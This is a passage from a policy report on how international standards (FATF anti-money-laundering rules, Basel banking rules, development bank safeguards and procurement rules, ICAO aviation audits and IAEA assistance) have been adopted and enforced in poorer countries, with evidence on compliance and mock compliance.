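| Low-risk customer | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Mention of FATF's rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| Customer from a corrupt country, working in government procurement | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Customer with signs of a terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |

*Share of emails in each group. The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker identification.*

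Firms were as likely to make an offer without proper checks to a customer who looked like a corrupt official as to a low-risk customer. They were more cautious when they saw signs of terrorism, but mostly by ignoring the email. Reminding firms of the international rule had no significant effect.

Surprisingly, firms in tax havens, which have the worst reputation, obeyed the rule most often, followed by firms in poor countries and then firms in rich ones. Zimmerman reports that it was three times as hard to get an untraceable company in tax havens as in rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found that firms in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, were significantly less compliant than firms in developing countries. AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), an account on a political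 science journal's site, is slightly more cautious, describing poor countries as only "sometimes" more compliant than rich ones.

US firms were especially bad at checking customers' identities. Of the 829 emails they received from the low-risk customer, 92 led to an offer to set up a company without proper identification, and 3 led to an offer that required full identification. The United States was therefore one of the easiest places in the world to get an untraceable company, even though it had pushed hardest for anti-laundering rules.

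A lack of money or expertise cannot be the main reason firms break the rule, since firms in poor countries often followed it better than firms in rich ones. Outside pressure is a more likely explanation. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the experiment with a record of financial laws in 61 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2015. In 2000, tax havens had weaker rules than most large economies. By 2010, after years of pressure from those economies, most havens had stricter written rules, and the experiment suggests that their firms had also become more careful. Havens often license and inspect these firms, while in many other countries anyone can sell companies without a licence.

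In 2020 and 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 firms. Many countries had tightened their rules in the meantime, but in the preliminary results compliance had not improved worldwide and may have fallen. Both rounds tested only one rule and one kind of business, so they do not show whether banks follow the rest of FATF's standards. But its executive secretary said in 2019 that there was "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures FATF expects of banks.

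### Countries that lost their banks

The rules have most clearly harmed people with no part in money laundering. To send dollars abroad, a small Caribbean bank needs an account with a large international bank, called a correspondent, which passes the payments on. If the correspondent earns little from the account and could be fined over a single bad payment, it has good reason to close the account.

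Many international banks have stopped serving small or poor countries. According to Morse, Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks now have one each, and that bank can charge more. For a while, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. When banks leave, people in poor or fragile states can find it hard to receive money from relatives abroad or pay for imports. FATF is only partly responsible, since other banking rules also made small accounts less profitable.

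The damage can last after a country leaves the grey list. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back. A correspondent bank can close an account in weeks, but opening a new one takes checks and staff time that the revenue from a small market may not justify. FATF has told banks to judge customers individually rather than drop whole countries, but this has had limited success because FATF does not control the banks' decisions.

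In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria so that it would list the poorest countries less often and give them longer to improve before being listed. In doing so it conceded the point made by Sharman and others that the system had put much of its pressure on countries that matter little to global laundering.

### Basel rules in countries without Basel banks

Officials from a few rich countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, in 1974. Brazil, China, India and several others joined in 2009, but most low-income countries have never been members.

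The committee is best known for its rules on capital, the part of a bank's funding that its owners lose first if loans go bad. The first set, issued in 1988 and now called Basel I, required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Loans to ordinary companies counted in full and required $8 of capital per $100 lent, while most home mortgages counted at half and required $4. Basel II, from 2004, let banks base the weights on credit ratings or on their own statistical models. After the financial crisis, Basel III raised the requirements and added rules on how much cash and easily sold assets a bank must hold.

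The Basel Committee wrote these rules for large international banks. In a country where almost no company has a credit rating, the ratings-based part of Basel II changes little, because an unrated company usually gets the same risk weight as before. Letting banks use their own models is riskier, since the supervisor needs specialists who can check the models. A regulator with a few dozen staff might do better to spend their time finding out whether banks are lending to their own directors.

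The IMF and the World Bank promote a more basic set of standards. In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, they started the Financial Sector Assessment Program. Its teams test how a country's banks would cope with a shock, and often grade its supervision against the Basel Core Principles, which cover matters such as whether the supervisor is independent and whether it can close a failing bank. The principles do not require a poor country to adopt Basel II or III. The assessment is voluntary for most countries, but governments know that investors and rating agencies may read a published report, so a poor grade can hurt a country even when no loan depends on it.

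#### East Asia after the crisis

In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter studied what happened when Indonesia, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia promised to adopt international standards after the crisis of 1997 and 1998. The first three had large IMF loans with conditions on bank reform, while Malaysia had refused an IMF loan. Walter compared the written rules on bank supervision, corporate governance, accounting and the publication of economic data with what companies and supervisors did.

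The most common problem was compliance on paper only, which Walter calls "mock compliance". It is most likely when outsiders would punish an open refusal, real compliance would be expensive for powerful domestic companies, and outsiders have trouble telling whether compliance is real.

Bank capital meets all three conditions. Suppose a bank has lent $100 million to companies and has $10 million of capital. It reports a ratio of 10 percent, which is above the minimum. If borrowers will never repay $5 million of those loans, the bank should write them off, leaving $5 million of capital against $95 million of loans. Its ratio is then about 5 percent, which is below the minimum. If the supervisor lets the bank keep treating the bad loans as good, the Basel rule remains in force on paper but does not ensure that the bank has enough capital.

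The four countries did better at publishing economic data on time, which anyone can check and which costs private companies almost nothing. Ease of checking will also matter for AI rules, because an outsider can easily see whether a developer has published a safety framework but not whether its tests were any good.

IMF loans do not explain the differences between the countries very well. South Korea borrowed and went furthest in reforming bank supervision. Indonesia also borrowed, under some of the most detailed conditions, but its practice changed least. Malaysia generally did better than Indonesia without an IMF programme. Walter argues that domestic politics mattered more, especially whether the government was willing to impose losses on banks and the business groups that depended on them. Four countries are too few to measure the effect of a loan, but Indonesia's case shows that strict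 conditions did not guarantee enforcement.

#### Low-income regulators

IMF conditions required few of the poorest countries to adopt Basel II or III, and the IMF and the World Bank often advised against hurrying. Many of these countries adopted parts of the rules anyway. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (Emily Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines why through eleven case studies, mostly from Africa.

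Some of the pressure to adopt Basel II and III came from politicians. Rwanda's government wanted to make the country a financial centre and saw the newest standards as a way to show investors it was serious, even though the country's banks were small and simple. Banks that wanted to open branches abroad could also favour the rules, because a foreign regulator is more likely to admit a bank whose home supervisor follows a standard it knows. Regulators met colleagues from other countries at conferences and training courses, where these standards were regarded as up-to-date professional practice.

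The lenders had more influence in some places than in others. In the West African monetary union, whose eight members share a central bank, regulators were close to the IMF, and its advice helped persuade them to adopt the newer Basel rules. Ethiopia saw little to gain from those rules and did not adopt them. At the time, it kept foreign banks out, its own banks did not operate abroad, and its government wanted to direct credit itself.

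In Angola, Jones's team found something close to Walter's mock compliance. The authorities adopted international standards partly to reassure foreign banks, while politically connected local banks escaped strict supervision. The need for reassurance was urgent because foreign correspondent banks had cut Angola's access to dollars in the mid-2010s. The authorities did not fully succeed, and Angola has been on the grey list since October 2024, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026).

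States in these cases often had sensible reasons for adopting the rules, even where the rules fitted badly. A regulator that adopts Basel III may benefit from the signal this sends to foreign investors. But scarce staff then have to work on problems that their banks do not have, and banks may lend less to small firms if the new rules make those loans more expensive.

### How much the loans added

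The timing of money-laundering laws helps separate the effect of the lenders' work from that of the list. The IMF and the World Bank had assessed countries and trained officials for most of a decade before 2010, yet only about 20 countries had a strong law against terrorist financing by then. That number rose fivefold in the six years after the new list appeared. Expert help had clearly not been enough to make most governments act. It probably helped them act faster once they wanted to, because a ministry with trained lawyers and a model law can draft a bill in months.

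Lenders have sometimes backed FATF's demands with loan conditions of their own. FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018. A year later the IMF approved a loan of about $6 billion, and the programme's targets included stronger measures against money laundering to help the country leave the list. Pakistan left it in October 2022. It had good reason to make the changes even without the IMF, so it is unclear how much the loan condition added beyond a second deadline.

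The Basel cases show the same pattern. IMF loans put bank reform on the agenda in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand when those governments had few other places to borrow. After the crisis, they needed the IMF's money less, and whether supervisors enforced the rules depended mainly on domestic politics. Rwanda, which was trying to attract investors, adopted newer standards than any lender required.

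## How have safeguard policies and purchasing rules carried standards through financed projects?

A government that adopts a banking standard to reassure investors can decide how strictly to apply it, but it has less freedom on a road or power line that a development bank is paying for. The bank reviews the plans, approves the larger contracts and can stop paying during construction. Its standards can therefore apply on the building site, including to foreign companies, even where the country has no law on the subject.

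### A solar project in Micronesia

The Federated States of Micronesia has about 114,000 people on islands spread over 2,700 kilometres. In Chuuk, the most populous of its four states, more than half of households have no electricity. The World Bank's *Access and Renewable Increase for Sustainable Energy Project* (2025) describes a $42 million grant for solar mini-grids, larger solar plants and repairs to the existing networks.

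The grant comes with the Bank's safeguard policy, which sets rules on the harm a financed project may do and how the borrower must manage that harm. Since October 2018, the core of this policy has been ten standards on subjects such as working conditions, pollution, resettlement and biodiversity.

Bank staff screen each project and put it in one of four risk categories, from low to high. They consider the project's type, size and location, and whether the borrower is able and willing to manage the risks (Lorenzo 2025, *The contribution of international financial institutions to international sustainable development law*). The same power line may therefore count as riskier in a country with a weak environment ministry. Riskier projects need a more thorough assessment. Staff rated the Micronesian project "moderate" and found seven of the ten standards relevant.

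The borrower has to carry out that assessment. Micronesia's officials could not do it site by site because engineers had not yet settled the designs and exact locations. The FSM Department of Resources and Development's *Environmental and Social Management Framework* (2024) therefore sets out a procedure for assessing each mini-grid later. Officials fill in a screening form, check the work against a list of things the project may not fund, and plan for the risks they find. The framework also lists the gaps between Micronesian law and the Bank's standards, since the project has to meet both. One annex covers what workers should do if they dig up unexploded bombs, which is a real possibility in Chuuk because US aircraft attacked a Japanese naval base there in 1944.

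A government's promises go into a commitment plan, like the one for Cameroon's statistics project. Micronesia had to recruit an environmental and social officer within six months of its grant taking effect. Lorenzo points out that such loan and grant contracts are international agreements, so the standards in them legally bind the borrower.

During construction, project staff monitor the work and report to the Bank. An islander with a complaint about land, for example, can take it to the project's grievance office or to a complaints service at the Bank. People who believe the Bank broke its own policies can ask its independent Inspection Panel to investigate. The Panel's findings can embarrass management into changing a project, but the Panel cannot order anyone to pay compensation.

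### From the World Bank to private banks

The World Bank began writing environmental and social policies in the 1980s. In 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own resettlement rules on India's Sardar Sarovar dam, and a year later the Bank created the Inspection Panel to hear complaints. The Inter-American, Asian and African development banks then adopted similar policies and set up their own complaint bodies.

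According to Lorenzo, the banks' policies have grown more alike partly by design and partly by accident. Their staff have similar training and experience, and their complaint bodies cite one another's reports. Even the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in 2016, took its framework largely from the older lenders. Similar rules also make it easier for banks to share a project. For a 2024 solar plant in India, the AIIB relied on the Asian Development Bank's safeguard policy.

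Shareholders have pushed the banks in the same direction. *Streamlining MDB environmental, social and procurement safeguards while maintaining high standards* (Getzel and Humphrey 2024) compares how far in advance eight lenders publish assessments of their riskiest projects. The period for public-sector projects is 120 days at the Asian Development Bank, the African Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which has since extended its safeguards to digital risks. This period probably comes from a 1989 US law, the Pelosi Amendment, under which US representatives at these banks may not vote for a project with significant environmental effects unless its assessment has been available for at least 120 days. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which the United States never joined, asks for only 60 days.

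In 2003, after campaigns against dams and pipelines they had financed, ten commercial banks based the Equator Principles on the rules of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies. A bank that joins promises to sort large projects by risk, to make the client assess them, and to write the client's duties into the loan contract. In rich countries with strong environmental laws, the main test is compliance with national law. Elsewhere the client has to meet the IFC's standards, so a mining company in Zambia may have to follow them even if it has never borrowed from a development bank.

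The Equator Principles are voluntary and cover only project-related finance, a small part of what most large banks do. Four of the biggest US banks left in early 2024, including Citigroup, one of the founders.

### National law and the cost of compliance

The safeguards have had much less visible effect on national law than on other lenders. Most of the banks can let a borrower follow its own law on a project if that law is close enough to their standards. How often they do so is a rough measure of whether the standards have become part of national law.

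Getzel and Humphrey report that the Asian Development Bank approved the use of national safeguards only once in ten years, for India's state-owned power grid company. The bank put more than $50 million into helping countries improve their safeguard laws and guidelines between 2009 and 2020. Its own evaluators found some good results, but they also found that the help was mostly tied to particular projects. The Inter-American Development Bank chose Guyana as the first country whose system it would compare with its own, but the government pulled out because it found the process too onerous.

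These figures probably make national laws look worse than they are. Getzel and Humphrey found that bank staff avoid relying on a country's system even where the policy allows it, because checking a project against the bank's own rules is easier and safer for them. Nearly every country now has some law on environmental impact assessment. The lenders' demands probably helped spread these laws, but so did the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments endorsed such assessments.

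The record is better inside financed projects. Getzel and Humphrey cite independent studies that found the standards highly effective at limiting harm. But the standards apply only to those projects, and the World Bank's framework doesn't cover all of the Bank's lending. Budget support and results-based loans have separate, briefer provisions.

The burden of safeguards on borrowers is mostly delay and staff time. Some banks' guidelines run to more than 300 pages, and a government that borrows from several banks may have to describe the same risk differently for each. Micronesia's draft framework for a project of only moderate risk was 103 pages long. An expert group advising the G20 thought that several banks could halve the time needed to start a project if they matched their financial, social and environmental checks more closely to the risk.

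Getzel and Humphrey report that approvals are so burdensome that borrowers and bank staff sometimes avoid complicated projects altogether, including ones that could do a lot of good. Lenders in the Pacific have responded by agreeing on a shared approach that lets a small state satisfy several of them with one process and one set of documents.

### Why the World Bank started writing rules for contractors

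A safeguard policy binds the government that signs the loan, but much of the harm on a building site comes from the companies it hires. The World Bank learned this from a road project in Uganda, where the arrival of construction workers led to the sexual exploitation and abuse of children. The Bank acknowledged in a report that it had failed to manage the influx of workers. *World Bank Procurement*, an April 2022 briefing by Bank Information Center, an advocacy group that had campaigned on the case, traces how the Bank then changed the terms on which borrowers hire contractors.

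A company bidding for construction work must now submit a code of conduct that all its workers will sign, and declare any contract that a client suspended or ended in the past five years over environmental or social failures. The winner writes a plan for preventing abuse, which the government must check before construction starts. The contract includes penalties for breaking these promises.

The World Bank set stricter rules for projects with a high risk of abuse that began procurement after January 2021. If the engineer supervising the work learns of a breach, the case goes to an independent disputes board, which has 42 days to decide. A company that loses cannot bid on Bank projects for at least two years. According to the Bank Information Center, no development bank had previously disqualified contractors for social or environmental failures.

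This changes who has to obey the standard. Uganda's government answers to the World Bank for meeting the safeguards, while a foreign builder has no agreement with the Bank. But once the Bank makes the government put a standard into the construction contract, the builder owes it to the government to meet that standard, even if Ugandan law doesn't require it. The ban also applies abroad, so a builder that ignores the rules in Uganda can lose work in Vietnam, where the Ugandan government has no authority.

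Enforcement still starts with the borrower and its engineer. A ministry that badly wants its road finished may be reluctant to report the only company building it. This is one reason the Bank reviews important contracts itself before the government signs them.

### Bidding documents and quality scores

Most large lenders give borrowers standard bidding documents for big international contracts. The borrower fills in the details of the job but keeps most of the terms, so when a bank adds a clause to its template, it soon appears in tenders in dozens of countries.

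A bank can also reward good practice without requiring it. Under the World Bank's "rated criteria", the buyer gives points for things other than price. Borrowers have been able to use these criteria since 2016. Since 2023 they have been required to use them, with some exceptions, in international purchases that use the Bank's standard documents, according to the World Bank (2026).

The effect of quality criteria depends on how much weight they get. Suppose one company bids $10 million and earns 50 out of 100 for quality, while a rival bids $11 million and earns 80. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the other gets 91. If quality counts for 10 percent, the cheaper bid wins by 95 points to 90. If it counts for 40 percent, the rival wins by about 87 to 80. In 2025 the World Bank introduced minimum weights for quality, so borrowers can't include the criteria but give them almost no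 influence.

Purchasing rules can be stricter without slowing purchases. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group found that purchases have become faster since the Bank reformed its procurement rules, although complex and highly competitive ones could still be more efficient.

Development banks together put close to $200 billion a year into their operations. Ten multilateral development banks (2025) compared their purchasing rules as of July 2025 in a joint note. At all ten, the borrower buys and the bank reviews the purchases, and the bank can suspend payments or cancel funding if the borrower breaks the agreed procedures. All ten also let borrowers judge bids on criteria other than price. They differ on which companies may bid and on what happens to those that cheat.

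| Lender | Open to companies from any country | Publishes a blacklist | Formally shares bans with other banks | Rules explicitly require refunds after improper purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EBRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| African Development Bank | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asian Development Bank | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inter-American Development Bank | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
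| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Investment Bank | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Council of Europe Development Bank | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Islamic Development Bank | No | No | No | No |
| New Development Bank | No | No | No | Yes |

*Lenders marked "No" in the first column generally limit bidding to companies from their member countries, but can grant waivers.*

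Some lenders also rely more on national law than others do. The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded, mainly uses the borrower's own purchasing rules. A clause in the World Bank's template would not automatically apply to New Development Bank projects, though a borrower could choose to add it.

### Shared blacklists

The strongest penalty development banks can impose on a dishonest supplier is to bar it from future contracts. In April 2010 five of them agreed to enforce one another's bans for fraud, corruption, collusion and coercion, and the World Bank began applying the agreement in July 2011. If one of the five publicly bars a company for more than a year, the other four normally do the same.

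In a typical case, from a project in Myanmar, the World Bank Sanctions Board (2021) barred a company and some of its affiliates for at least one year and four months over a fraudulent practice in *Sanctions Board Decision No. 131*. The ban would not end automatically, because the company had to meet conditions for its release. Another company, Glocoms, was barred for at least eight years. According to the World Bank's *Notes on Debarred Firms and Individuals* (2026), the ban extends to every business Glocoms controls, and Glocoms must satisfy the Bank's integrity compliance office before it can return.

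Conditional release lets the Bank influence how a company runs itself. The Bank publishes guidelines on the anti-fraud and anti-corruption controls it expects companies to have. *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines* (Eastwood, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Bank issued the first full update to these guidelines in 15 years.

Purchasing rules can help change a supplier's conduct, as they did at the Canadian engineering group SNC-Lavalin. In 2013 the World Bank barred one of the group's subsidiaries and more than 100 affiliates from Bank-financed contracts for ten years, over misconduct connected with a bridge in Bangladesh and an electricity project in Cambodia. To end the ban early, the group had to build a compliance programme that met the Bank's guidelines. The Bank lifted the ban in 2021, two years early. SNC-Lavalin also had other reasons to reform, since it faced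 criminal charges in Canada and had replaced its top managers.

### Forced labour in solar panels

Lenders find it harder to influence a manufacturer that never bids for the contract. In 2021 reports linked solar companies to forced labour in Xinjiang, the Chinese region that produced much of the world's polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels. The World Bank responded with a mandatory rule for purchases from 1 January 2022. The Bank's *Project Procurement* explains that when panels are part of a project's core functions, bidders must submit a forced-labour declaration and meet extra qualification requirements. The contract must include stronger terms on forced labour, and the Bank must review the purchase in advance. The rule also covers national tenders and contracts that a government awards without competition.

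The World Bank's *Procurement Framework* still lists the document as current in 2026, and borrowers are using it. In April 2026, the FSM Department of Finance and Administration (2026) invited companies to apply to build the five mini-grids in Chuuk, which have a budget of $9.8 million. Applicants and specialised subcontractors must declare any construction contract that a client suspended or ended in the past five years over environmental or social breaches, including "Forced Labor in Solar components".

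The question identifies only companies that have already lost a contract or faced a financial penalty over the problem. A builder that has used tainted panels for years without anyone noticing can truthfully say it has nothing to declare at this stage. The later declarations and contract terms require more information, but the builder may not have it, because it buys panels from a company that buys cells from another company, which leaves the builder several steps away from the polysilicon plant.

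Ethical Trade Norway (2026) concludes that ordinary purchasing requirements and supplier assurances are rarely enough in this industry. Production is concentrated in a few places, buyers can trace little of it, and outsiders have few opportunities to investigate conditions on site. *Unplugging China's Gulags* (2023), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also calls the World Bank's oversight weak. The think tank's politics are a reason for caution, but the Norwegian guide gives this criticism some support.

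Other funders have set simpler conditions. EARF's *Sustainable Supply Chains* describes a fund for companies that bring electricity to poor households. The fund asks applicants to name their primary suppliers, and an applicant that has bought from Xinjiang can still get money if it proves that it has stopped. An official told Devex that the US government's development lender refused to finance projects "known to be supporting forced labor". These conditions are easier to check than a general promise to avoid forced labour, but they too depend on what the funder can find out about the supply chain.

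There is little public evidence that any of these lenders changed how manufacturers make their panels. A US law that has blocked most imports linked to Xinjiang since June 2022 had a clearer effect. Several large manufacturers set up separate supply chains that use polysilicon from elsewhere for panels going to the United States, and kept using Xinjiang material for other customers. A $9.8 million contract in Chuuk gives them far less reason to change. Lenders would have more influence if they all made the same demand, but the five banks that share a blacklist have not extended their agreement to forced labour.

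## What did technical assistance achieve in aviation, nuclear safety and cybercrime law?

A development bank's leverage over a project such as Micronesia's mini-grids ends with the last payment. In aviation, nuclear safety and cybercrime, many poorer states adopted foreign standards with little lending involved. Experts drafted laws, trained officials and returned to check progress. A state could lose air routes for ignoring the aviation experts, but there was usually no penalty for ignoring advice on cybercrime.

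### How ICAO audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the safety standards for international flights but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Each government licenses its own pilots and inspects its own airlines, and other countries normally accept those licences when a foreign plane lands.

Accidents rose in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began auditing governments. Its auditors used a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A state's score is the share of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. Every question counts equally, so a missing regulation lowers the score as much as an inspection that nobody carried out.

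The audits divide a regulator's work into eight parts. The table shows three of them.

| Region | Aviation law | Qualified staff | Resolving safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and Central Africa | 68 → 83 | 35 → 61 | 29 → 36 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 59 → 74 | 31 → 60 | 24 → 38 |
| Asia and Pacific | 70 → 69 | 48 → 57 | 56 → 57 |
| Middle East | 75 → 84 | 47 → 63 | 54 → 61 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 79 → 85 | 57 → 67 | 69 → 70 |
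| North and Central America, Caribbean | 80 → 75 | 54 → 64 | 64 → 57 |
| South America | 80 → 78 | 55 → 66 | 65 → 64 |

*Average scores in percent, 2014 → 2024.*

Both African regions made large gains in law and staff, where outsiders can help most easily. A consultant can draft an aviation act, and a donor can pay for inspectors' training. By 2024 West and Central Africa scored nearly as well as Europe on law, but only half as well on resolving safety problems. If an airline has skipped maintenance checks, an inspector has to make it correct the fault and, if necessary, ground its planes, which is awkward when the inspector's own government owns the airline.

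ICAO's procedures also make legal progress easier to record. Its staff can often check a new law from documents, but they generally have to visit a country to see whether inspections take place.

Scores can fall as well. Among states that ICAO audited more than once in those ten years, scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. One likely reason for the declines is staff turnover, since an airline can usually pay a trained inspector more than a ministry can. In 2025 auditors recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), and reviews or other activities for seven states were postponed.

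A determined government can still improve quickly. Nigeria's score rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in April 2026, as the trade site LogistAfrica reported in *Nigeria*. The second figure came from a validation mission, in which ICAO checks the corrections a state says it has made. A validation mission is probably an easier test than a full new audit.

Several groups of small or poor states also share inspectors through regional bodies, such as the one run by the East African Community. This suits a country with too few airliners to keep a full team of specialists busy. But each government remains responsible for its own airlines and still needs enough staff to understand what the regional inspectors tell it.

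### How a failing regulator costs its airlines routes

ICAO publishes the scores and issues a public warning about any state with a "significant safety concern", meaning its oversight is too weak to ensure operators follow the standards. Three African states had such a warning in 2025, according to the African Airlines Association's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026). The heavier penalties come from governments that control access to valuable markets.

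The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its rating of foreign regulators to a 1990 crash in New York, in which a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and 73 people died. The FAA assesses the government's oversight rather than individual airlines, and it uses the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), not its own. A country that meets them is rated Category 1. Airlines from a country that falls short, rated Category 2, can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, as the FAA explained when it downgraded Malaysia.

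Mexico had much more to lose than Malaysia, because the United States is by far its largest foreign air market. The FAA downgraded Mexico from Category 1 in May 2021, which barred Mexican airlines from opening US routes and US airlines from selling seats on Mexican partners' flights under their own names. US airlines could still add flights to Mexican beach resorts. The FAA sent experts to help the Mexican regulator, Mexico's congress amended the aviation law in 2023, and the country regained Category 1 that September.

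The FAA's experts helped Mexico fix the problem, and the lost routes gave it a reason to do so quickly. The FAA offers such help to any country that requests it after an assessment, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Some countries recover more slowly. Bangladesh and a group of small eastern Caribbean states that share a regulator were still in Category 2 on the FAA's list of ratings in April 2025.

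The EU goes further and bans airlines. It adopted a common list after bans by individual member states failed in 2005. One foreign airline banned by some member states flew to airports in neighbouring states and took its passengers the rest of the way by bus (European Commission, *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005*, 2019). The Commission can now bar all of a country's airlines if their regulator does not oversee them adequately. In December 2024 the list contained 129 airlines, 100 of them because of inadequate oversight in 15 countries (European Commission, *EU updates Air Safety List*, 2024).

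The Commission believes that the threat of a ban does more for safety than the ban itself, because it has investigated many airlines and banned only a small fraction of them. That is plausible, though the Commission was judging its own policy, and some of those airlines may have been safe all along. Some African aviation experts accuse Europe of listing African airlines to win routes for its own, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. A ban does help the banned airline's competitors, whatever the reason for it, but the Commission has also taken countries off the list once they improved, including Zambia, Kazakhstan and Mozambique.

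### Audit scores and accidents

Spence's 2013 master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as states' compliance with ICAO standards rose, whatever the state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. A 2015 article of the same title by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues used a statistical method suited to counts of rare events. It also found a relationship between compliance and fatality rates, but found that the rates varied with national income and population too.

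A richer country can afford both better inspectors and newer aircraft, so a correlation of this kind does not show that the inspectors prevented the crashes. In *Flying safe*, Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and found better safety records where regulation was stricter and law enforcement stronger, after allowing for the airlines' finances. This supports the idea that enforcement matters more than the text of a law, but they did not test the effect of ICAO's audits, the US rating or the EU list.

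ICAO's own argument is weaker. It compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at its best level of the previous 25 years while traffic grew. The gap is large, but the comparison assumes that flying would have become no safer without the audits, even though cockpit warning systems and engines were improving at the same time. ICAO acknowledges that technology contributed.

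Flying in Africa seems to have become safer at about the same pace as flying elsewhere, without closing much of the gap. In 2006 Africa's accident rate was 6.6 times the world average, according to figures cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit. In 2025 it was about six times the average, at 7.86 accidents per million flights against 1.32 worldwide (BusinessDay, *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports*). The two ratios may rest on different definitions of an accident, and the yearly rate varies widely. Africa had only seven accidents in 2025, and its rate the year before was 12.13 (Cyprus Mail, *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel*, 2026).

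### The nuclear bargain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks governments to accept its standards before it helps them. Most of the help they want has little to do with power stations. World Nuclear News' *IAEA welcomes technical cooperation growth* lists health, food, water and industrial uses among the areas it assists. A ministry might want a radiotherapy machine for cancer patients or help sterilising insect pests. The Guyana Chronicle reports that Guyana, which has no reactor, signed an agreement with the IAEA to get more of this help.

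The IAEA's model agreement for technical assistance commits the recipient government to apply the agency's safety standards to any work that uses the assistance. The government also promises to use it only for peaceful purposes and accepts provisions on safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that allow the IAEA to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. By November 2024, 146 states had such an agreement, by the IAEA's count.

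These agreements rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in exchange the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The exchange is loose, because any IAEA member can receive assistance, whether or not it has joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have received some assistance.

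The safety promise was also weak for a long time. In the mid-1990s the IAEA found that about fifty of the countries it was helping lacked basic systems for controlling radiation sources. A hospital could have a powerful source for treating cancer that no public authority had a record of. The danger was already well known in the field. In 1987 scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, broke open a source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died.

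The IAEA responded mostly by giving more help. It supplied model laws and measuring equipment, trained inspectors, and helped governments make inventories of their radiation sources. Many of these countries then passed radiation laws and set up regulators. Its governing board is supposed to consider safety before approving a project, so it could have cut these countries off instead, but patients would have lost cancer treatment. The signed undertaking seems to have achieved little until somebody paid for the staff to carry it out.

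### Expert reviews for countries planning a reactor

A country considering its first nuclear power plant can ask the IAEA for an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, which the agency has offered since 2009. The government first assesses itself on 19 subjects, including its laws, electricity grid, finances and plans for waste. A team of IAEA staff and foreign specialists then reads the assessment, interviews officials for about a week, and writes recommendations. The IAEA offers the review before the country commits to nuclear power, before it invites bids for a plant, and before the plant starts up. In a separate service, the IAEA compares the country's nuclear regulator with the agency's safety standards.

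Reviewers first assessed Kenya in 2015 and advised it to complete its nuclear legislation. In 2019 Kenya passed a law creating an independent regulator, and a follow-up team confirmed the progress in 2021. Kenya had already wanted such a law, so the review probably affected its timing and content more than the decision to have one. Because Kenya has no power reactor, nobody yet knows whether the regulator could make an owner shut one down.

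The United Arab Emirates did reach that stage. It hosted reviews of its plans and its regulator, and filled many of the regulator's posts with experienced foreigners before its first reactor started up in 2020. Few borrower states could afford to do the same, but most have similar reasons to invite the reviewers. An accident would hurt their own people first, and a good report can reassure reactor suppliers, banks and neighbouring countries.

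The IAEA cannot make a country host a review or follow its advice. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, its director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency's experts inspect a random sample of the world's reactors. The plan governments adopted a few months later only encouraged them to volunteer. Governments report on their own reactors under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and question one another about the reports, but they face no penalty for performing poorly.

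Breaches of safeguards are more serious, because the IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council. In 2007, after the Council imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, the board fully or partly suspended 22 of the agency's 55 assistance projects involving the country. Iran went on enriching uranium, because it valued the enrichment programme far more than the projects.

Assistance may even have helped some governments move towards nuclear weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), found that states receiving IAEA help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue such weapons. Governments that already want weapons may also seek this help, so it is hard to tell which led to the other. The finding does not apply to help with radiotherapy or pest control, but it is a good reason to ask what else a recipient could do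 with the skills it gains.

### Budapest-style cybercrime laws

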